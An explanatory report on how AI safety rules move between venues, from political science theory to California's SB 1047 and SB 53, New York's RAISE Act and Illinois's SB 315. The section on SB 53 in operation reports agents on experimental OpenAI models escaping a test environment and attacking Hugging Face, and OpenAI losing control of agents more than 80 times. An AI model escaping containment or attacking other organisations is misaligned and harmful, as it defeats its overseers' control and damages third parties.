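# Where AI safety rules are pursued after national efforts stall: changing venue and its delays

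## Venues, veto points and delay: the ideas needed

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and international agreements that aim to limit the harm AI systems can do. Many proposed rules fail in the legislature or negotiation where they begin, and their supporters often then try elsewhere. In September 2024, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest AI models. The New York legislature passed a bill with much the same aim in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Opponents also change venue, as when companies that dislike state laws have asked Congress to override them.

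Political scientists have studied this behaviour for decades, mostly in fields far from AI such as health insurance, nuclear power and forestry, but their terms apply well to AI. A venue is any body or procedure that can make, block or change a rule, such as a legislature, court, agency, ballot or international forum. Venue shopping means choosing the venue where one's side is most likely to win. A veto point is a step in a procedure at which someone can stop a proposal, such as a committee vote, a governor's signature, or a consensus rule that lets one state block a decision.

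A campaign can move down from a national government to a state or city, which shrinks the territory a rule will cover. It can move up to a regional body such as the European Union or to a world body, which widens the territory and usually adds parties who can refuse the rule. Taking a blocked proposal to a higher level is called escalation. A campaign can also move sideways, from a legislature to a court or from one treaty body to another, which can change who decides while leaving the territory much the same.

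### Who wants a wider fight

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) and *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a political conflict depends on its scope, meaning who and how many take part. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. A side that expects to win therefore tries to keep the conflict small and, if possible, out of public hands, while the losers appeal to public authority for relief. Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka, in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, quote the 1960 book's short version of the idea: "it is the weak who want to socialize conflict".

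Schattschneider took the unusual view that procedures that postpone a decision tend to widen the conflict, because they give people occasions to agitate. On this view, a bill that waits a year for a second vote may have more supporters or more opponents by then. He offered this as a way of looking at politics and did not test it.

Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008), in *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates*, drew on more than 300 interviews about 98 randomly selected issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They sorted the participants into 214 sides, of which 81 defended existing policy and 133 wanted to change it. The defenders did less, with about 23% drafting legislative language compared with 48% of the challengers. Only 17% of defenders named a lack of attention or support as a difficulty, compared with more than a third of challengers. The real gap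 in activity is probably larger, because the study left out defenders who felt so safe that they never mobilised.

In AI policy, defenders and challengers of the status quo can switch roles quickly. A developer that opposes a state bill is defending the status quo until the governor signs it. The developer then becomes the challenger, and a wider venue such as Congress becomes more attractive.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied this idea about scope to institutions in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the usual starting point for work on venue shopping. They followed issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking through the twentieth century and found long quiet periods interrupted by abrupt change. During the quiet periods, a small group of officials and interested companies controls an issue, helped by its favourable public image. Such a group controlled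 civilian nuclear power while Americans associated it with progress and cheap electricity, but began to lose control when opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage.

Opponents with a new image of an issue need a venue for it. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their proposal for the book, observed that different venues can accept different definitions of the same issue at the same time. A concern about AI might count as consumer protection in a state legislature, as negligence in a court and as arms control at the United Nations. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, later concluded from this that a campaign that stalls in one venue may succeed in another, and that the states can sometimes act on a problem that has not reached the national agenda, or the reverse.

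Groups often choose venues less carefully than the word "shopping" suggests. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad. She accepted the basic theory but found that the choice of venue can be more experimental and less calculated than most accounts assume. Groups also pick venues that suit their organisational needs and identity, and they sometimes move because they have come to understand the problem differently. *Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of people lobbying on charter schools in three US states, found that a lack of resources limited the number of venues they targeted, and that most were drawn to any venue already working on the issue. A change of venue is therefore weak evidence of a plan, since an organisation full of litigators, for example, will tend to sue whether or not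 a court offers the best odds.

Venue shopping can backfire, as Pralle (2006) pointed out in *The "Mouse That Roared"*, a study of Canadian municipalities that restricted lawn and garden pesticides. Pralle also noted that groups work to keep issues out of venues they would rather avoid.

### Where proposals stop

*Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut, 1990) examines why the same kind of lobby wins in one country and loses in another, using doctors as the example. Politicians in Switzerland, France and Sweden all proposed national health insurance and limits on medical fees, and leading private doctors in all three countries objected. By 1970, Sweden and France had national insurance and fee controls, and Sweden had also put every hospital doctor on a salary. Switzerland had failed to enact national insurance despite many attempts.

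The strength of the profession does not explain this pattern. Swedish doctors lost the most, although they were the scarcest of the three, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 compared with 710 in Switzerland, and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association. Immergut looked instead at the series of decisions that a bill had to survive. The Swedish cabinet had reliable majorities in both houses, so nobody at a later stage could overturn its decisions. French cabinets under the Fourth Republic had no such majority, and doctors with friends in parliament could win concessions there. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already approved. On this account, a group's power comes from its access to the people who can block or change a bill, and groups that recognise this fight to move decisions to the venues that favour them.

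In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) counted actors, whereas Immergut had counted steps. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States, or each party in a European coalition government. A new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing one. Tsebelis calls the set of such policies the winset of the status quo. Large changes become impossible when the winset is small, which happens when there are many veto players, their views are far apart and each is internally cohesive.

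Suppose the strictness of an AI law runs from 0 (no law) to 10, and each player prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal. A legislature whose ideal is 3 will accept anything below 6, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. A sponsor whose ideal is 8 can therefore get a law of just under 6. If a governor whose ideal is 1 must also agree, the sponsor has to cut the bill to just under 2 or it will fail. Tsebelis calls the sponsor an agenda setter, someone who makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Setting the agenda becomes less of an advantage as the winset (the range of laws the others all prefer to no law) shrinks, as it does here when the governor is added.

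The theory groups countries in unfamiliar ways. The United States and Italy have many veto players, while the United Kingdom and Greece each have one. Moving from Congress to a US state does not shorten the formal procedure much, since nearly every state also has two chambers and a governor. But the players' positions are closer together where one party holds all three. The theory also predicts that judges and officials will act more independently where legislation is hard to change, which gives campaigners a reason to turn to the courts. It cannot predict whether a government that faces no obstacle will act, because a single veto player may change policy quickly or decline to introduce a bill at all.

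### Pressure from abroad and moves between treaties

In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a longer route around an obstacle at home. They studied networks of activists who share principles and work across borders, and argued that these networks give citizens more access and voice in international politics. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises their best-known model, the boomerang. Local activists who are blocked by their own government ask international organisations for help. These organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions, which then put pressure on the government that blocked the activists.

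The foreign venue in this model need not adopt any rule of its own. Campaigners use it to put pressure on the venue at home, so they can fail to win a treaty and still get what they wanted. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes the reverse path, in which international organisations blocked at the international level start a campaign that passes through local politics before returning to the international forum.

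States also shop among venues. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer 2004) describes how developing countries took their objections to TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, to international bodies for biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose mandates were closer to their own interests. There they questioned the established rules and began to generate new principles and norms. TRIPS remained in force, so several bodies of rules now covered overlapping subjects, and a bargain that had seemed settled was open to dispute again. Governments unhappy with a forum on weapons or technology can also move to another, and so can governments that were content with the old one.

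### What a second venue does to the odds

Suppose a bill has to pass six veto points: a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, a vote on the final text, and the governor's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each one it reaches, its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If its supporters also try in a second venue with the same odds, and the two results are independent, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.738 × 0.738, or about 54%, so the chance of at least one success is about 46%. A single venue with only three such veto points would give them a better chance, about 51%.

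Real venues are not independent. The same companies lobby in both, the same experts testify, and one technical objection can sink both bills. Suppose that three of the six obstacles are shared, so that the bill clears them in both venues or in neither. The chance of clearing the shared three is 0.8³, or 0.512, and the chance of then clearing the other three in at least one venue is 1 − 0.488², or about 0.76. The chance of passing in at least one venue is the product of these, about 39%. After a defeat in the first venue, the chance of passing in the second is about 17%, compared with 26% if the venues were independent, because the defeat makes it more likely that a shared obstacle is blocking the bill.

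Other links between venues make policy change more likely. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones cite US welfare reform, in which the states took the lead, and the tobacco settlement, which grew out of legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general. Others copied these local innovations until the innovations had changed national policy. In such periods one change makes the next more likely, which Baumgartner and Jones call positive feedback. They also describe negative feedback, in which pressure from one side prompts counter-pressure from the other. Lobbyists also follow issues from one venue to another. *Lobbying Across Branches* traced advocates through California's legislature, executive, courts and ballot initiatives, and found that past success predicted whether they would mobilise again when an issue changed venue.

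Opponents of a rule also get further attempts. Suppose the laws in the example must survive a lawsuit and then an attempted federal override, with an 80% chance of surviving each, and that a loss in either would invalidate the laws in both venues. The 46% chance falls to 29%, hardly better than a single venue without such challenges. The 80% figure is made up for illustration, but the comparison explains why opponents who lose in a state capital might prefer one fight in Washington to separate fights in fifty states.

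### Rules that reach beyond their borders

A campaign can sometimes succeed by winning in one large market, because that market's rules can change what firms do in others. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cars that complied so they could sell there, and other states and later the federal government adopted similar limits. Vogel argued that a rich market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere, although many people had feared that trade would lower them.

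The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a related argument about the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both titled *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford argued that a rule spreads by market forces alone only when several conditions hold together. The market must be large, and its regulators must have both the capacity and the will to impose strict rules. They must regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Firms must also find it cheaper to follow one standard worldwide than to run separate versions. Under these conditions, firms follow the rule in other countries too. Governments there may later write it into law, sometimes because firms that have already paid to comply want their domestic rivals to do the same.

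AI models meet the last condition for some rules but not others. A company that trains one large model for the whole world would find it very expensive to train another for Europe, so it may well follow a European rule about training or pre-release testing everywhere. A rule about how a product labels its output can stay local, since the company can switch the label on in one market or withhold the product there. Even a rule that companies follow elsewhere has no legal force outside the jurisdiction that made it, so a firm that follows Californian practice in Texas can stop whenever it likes.

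### Measuring the delay

Two measures help compare these routes. Time to adoption runs from the first formal proposal of a rule to its adoption in any venue. Time to obligation runs from the same proposal to the day the rule's main duties first bind anyone. Neither measure restarts after a veto or a move to a new venue, since that would hide the delay it is meant to capture.

Suppose a legislator introduces a bill in January of one year and the governor vetoes it that September. Another state adopts a version of it in June of the second year, and its duties begin in January of the third. Measured from the bill's introduction, time to adoption is 17 months and time to obligation is 24. If the second state's legislature then postpones the duties by a year, only time to obligation changes, growing to 36 months. A proposal that has not passed anywhere has no time to adoption yet, only a minimum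 that grows every month, and leaving such proposals out of averages makes every route look faster than it is.

The time a rule takes to pass means little unless we also know what the rule says. In the example of the governor who would accept nothing above 2, the sponsor could have had a law at once by giving up two thirds of what the legislature was ready to pass, and measured only by time, that would count as the quickest route. A fair comparison therefore has to record which companies a rule covers, what it requires of them, who enforces it and what the penalties are, both when it is first proposed and when it is adopted. A change of venue can strengthen a text as well as weaken it, if the new decision-makers want more than the old ones did. It can also change the kind of rule. A state legislature and the UN General Assembly might each take two years to adopt a text on the same danger,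 but General Assembly resolutions are generally not binding on states, so the wait for a binding rule would continue after the second text was adopted.

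## California: from a vetoed bill to a signed law

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, when state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature on 7 February 2024. Wiener said he would have preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. California was a strong alternative because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there. The bill would in effect have set a national standard (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and that prospect prompted an intense lobbying campaign against it.

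SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would have submitted their plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also set duties for companies that rented out large amounts of computing power.

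### The route through the legislature

A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which examine its substance, then to an appropriations committee, which examines its cost, and then to a vote of the full chamber. The second chamber repeats these steps. If it amends the bill, the first chamber votes again on the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. A bill can stop in at least eight places. The appropriations stage is the least visible. The committees hold costly bills in a "suspense file" and decide whether hundreds of them advance in one sitting, usually without explanation.

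Maria Bustamante's account for the European Audiovisual Observatory gives the main dates and votes. The Senate passed SB 1047 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. On 15 August, the day the Assembly's appropriations committee released the bill, Wiener amended it substantially in response to industry advice. He removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, as the AI developer Anthropic had asked. The Assembly passed the new version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then accepted it 30 to 9.

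Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine even though the bill had become milder. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Enough senators had voted for the bill to meet that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short. The legislature had also not overridden any governor since about 1980, so Newsom's decision was in practice final.

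### The veto of September 2024

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him, arguing that some of the dangers it addressed were federal matters. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it the next day. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported the bill. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it.

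The argument that California should leave AI safety to Congress was a form of venue shopping. Congress was not close to passing anything, so accepting the argument would have meant having no rule for the time being.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (California Governor's Office, 2024). He mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He rejected leaving the matter to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not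 act.

Business groups welcomed the veto. Jennifer Barrera, head of the California Chamber of Commerce, said in a Chamber statement that the bill would have stifled innovation, but she expected lawmakers to return to the subject in 2025. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had given up the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI development. The three sponsors promised to keep working on legislation in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

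### From an expert panel to SB 53

Newsom moved the question to a new venue he created. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced that he had enlisted Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and other experts to help the state develop guardrails. It also announced that he had signed SB 896, a narrower law under which the state's Office of Emergency Services would study threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure.

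Li co-led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, so one might have expected the group to reject the idea.

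In its draft of March 2025, which Ramirez (2025) summarised in *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*, the group asked lawmakers to consider disclosure of risks by AI companies, independent evaluation of their models, protection for whistleblowers and a way to inform the government of harmful models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final version, was published on 17 June and described its approach as "trust but verify". According to TIME, the group had taken comments from more than 60 experts. The report found that capabilities had advanced rapidly since the veto, citing a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists, and warned that the chance to establish effective rules might not last.

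Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version on 28 May (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*). On 9 July Wiener added the main safety duties. In a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented them as an application of the group's recommendations. A veto would now require Newsom to reject his own panel's advice.

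Opponents still won concessions in the Assembly, according to an analysis by its privacy committee, which had approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. Wiener dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. He also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The last major amendments came on 5 September. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI development would not wait for Washington to reach a consensus, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported.

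The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025 with 59 votes in favour, and the Senate agreed to the amended text by 29 to 8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). This time both chambers reached the two thirds needed to override a veto. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed the first one. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented it as a law that would protect the public and help innovation.

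Time to adoption, counted from the introduction of SB 1047, was 600 days, or a little under 20 months. Time to obligation was a little under 23 months, since the duties took effect on 1 January 2026. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, adoption would have taken less than eight months.

### What changed between the two texts

ZwillGen (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* list much of what Wiener left out of the second bill. The final versions of the two bills compare as follows.

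| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Redrawn |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Weakened |
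| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan; take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish, follow and yearly update a framework of the company's own design | Kept, without the duty of care |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly weakened |
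| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Providers of computing power | Must check who their largest customers are | None | Dropped |
| State oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None; the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection mainly for employees who work on critical safety risks | Narrowed |
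| Public computing (CalCompute) | Planned | Planned | Kept |
| Reports on new models and internal use | No equivalent | Public report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use to the state every three months | Added |

Under SB 1047, a first violation could have brought a penalty of about $10 million for a model that only just met the bill's cost threshold. That is ten times the maximum under SB 53, and the gap grows with the cost of training.

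Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press argued in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that the second law was a retreat, with lawmakers trading away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. He later reported, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), that late amendments had reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected most to the lack of any systematic check on whether companies keep their commitments, which would leave the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

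The best defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, argues that acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore makes companies disclose what they do, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the working group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is not a detached assessment. Its argument still explains why a law might begin with disclosure.

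The working group's advice does not explain all of the cuts, because it recommended independent evaluation as well as disclosure. According to the Assembly committee, audits were removed to satisfy opponents. Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 had no visible influence on SB 53 either. He had objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with very large revenues. SB 53 is a reasonable first step on disclosure, but it is weaker than SB 1047 on verification and liability. Because Newsom had to consent, the alternative in 2025 was probably no law at all. Tsebelis's theory describes this situation, in which a player with milder preferences holds a veto.

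### SB 53 in operation

SB 53 makes voluntary safety policies legally binding. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework that sorted its models by risk, and from January 2026 it could face a penalty for departing from that framework. The state was less ready than the companies. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported early in the year that the Office of Emergency Services had given developers contact details for incident reports but had not yet released an official reporting system. The office's first public summary of incidents is due in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports it has received.

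*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public accusation of a violation, made in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment at that level and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

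The dispute exposed a weakness in SB 53. The law holds companies to their own documents, so a vaguely worded document is harder to violate, and the law provides no outside auditor to decide what the wording means.

A more serious test followed in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener called the gap a mistake. The law's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also includes some cases where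 a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 1047 might have done better in some respects. It counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack within 72 hours. Yearly audits could have examined how the company contained its test models. A shutdown switch would probably have helped less, because OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

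OpenAI then reversed its position and asked for a stricter law, Constantin (2026) reported on 24 August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, a proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard. New York and Illinois had similar laws by then, so OpenAI had reason to care what the shared template contained.

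Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its caption does not cite SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, as Engadget reported in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, and orders requiring the company to secure and monitor its tests. These older laws carry a much lower penalty per violation than SB 53 but cover more kinds of conduct. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure came from the attorney general's investigation, which suggests that SB 53's reporting rules had left out much of what the state wanted to know.

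### The return of the vetoed provisions

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that restore part of the verification missing from SB 53. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 September he ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws and to recommend further changes by 16 November. Some of the ideas under consideration came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order gave officials until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the registry (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

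Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, proof that developers can shut their models down, and incident reports within 48 hours. Several of the recommendations go further than SB 1047, which gave developers 72 hours to report incidents. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI, a power SB 1047 did not include. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

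None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who will soon hold the veto, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Voters elected Wiener to Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, so he will not be in Sacramento to write the bill, but he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress. California still does not require frontier developers to undergo audits or have a shutdown capability, almost 34 months after Wiener first proposed both in February 2024.

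## New York and Illinois: other states copy and extend the California law

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced it on 5 March 2025, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

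The June text had more in common with the vetoed SB 1047 than with SB 53. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would have prohibited them from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to replace it, so none of these provisions will bind anyone.

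### How Hochul rewrote the bill without a veto

A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can offer to sign it as passed if legislators promise to pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, that changes the first. Legislators have a strong reason to agree, because the alternative is a veto. The New York Law Journal (2025) noted that Hochul has used this process actively, and technology companies had pressed her hard to temper the RAISE Act. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

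The Senate passed the amending bill 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026, the Assembly followed on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki. The second law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces everything the first one enacted on frontier models.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the texts, found that key definitions came almost word for word from SB 53. The new text drops the yearly audit, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the section on whistleblowers. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The June text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, but the new one applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual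 revenue. A well-funded company with little revenue can therefore train very large models and avoid most of the law.

Some of the changes made the law stricter. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries now count as a catastrophe, down from 100. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, and now within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay for its work. That office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York could tighten parts of its law without going back to the legislature. California's agencies cannot write such rules under SB 53.

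Newsom and Hochul used different procedures but ended up with similar laws. Newsom vetoed a bill and waited a year for one he could accept, while Hochul wrote her own terms into the bill she received. In Tsebelis's terms, the chapter amendment lets a governor set the agenda as well as block it, since legislators must choose between the governor's version and nothing. It also made adoption faster, at nine and a half months in New York compared with almost 20 in California. But New York's duties do not begin until 1 January 2027, so its time to obligation is just under 22 months, only about a month less than California's, despite the veto there.

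### Illinois brings back the audit

California had dropped mandatory audits from its bill, and New York had passed and then repealed them. Illinois became the first state to keep them when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026.

The bill moved very quickly. Its number dates from January 2025, but on 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that, according to Digital Policy Alert, replaced the whole text. The Senate passed the new version 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. More work went into the bill than those 16 days suggest, because legislators had been debating other AI bills that spring and could borrow most of the text from two existing laws. Opponents also could not turn to Governor Pritzker, who had confirmed before signing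 the bill that he would accept it.

SB 315 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, like the other two laws, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they decide to release a model and how they protect it from theft. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

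The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the harm it addresses as $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Press accounts differ on the damage figure. WTOP, carrying a story by Capitol News Illinois, put it at more than $1 million.

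The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reads the statute the same way. The text does not support WTOP's report that the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, or a table in the National Law Review that gives that date for incident reports, reports on new models and whistleblower protections. Reports on new models are due from 2027, but large developers must summarise in them the risk assessments they made under a framework that they need not have until 2028.

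From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the section on frameworks and disclosure. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require that the review take place on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Wiener's SB 1047 gained a yearly outside audit requirement through amendments in the California Assembly in the summer of 2024. Supporters of audits then waited about two years for a state to enact and keep such a requirement, and will have waited about three and a half years by the time it applies to any developer.

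The audit partly fixes a weakness that OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project exposed in California, because someone outside the company will now have to decide what a vague framework requires. But it does not test whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could do everything it promised in its framework and still release something risky. Illinois and New York also copied California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go unreported in all three states.

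The three laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same 24-hour deadline for urgent incidents. They differ on the following points, most of which appear in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
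| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Deadline for other incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
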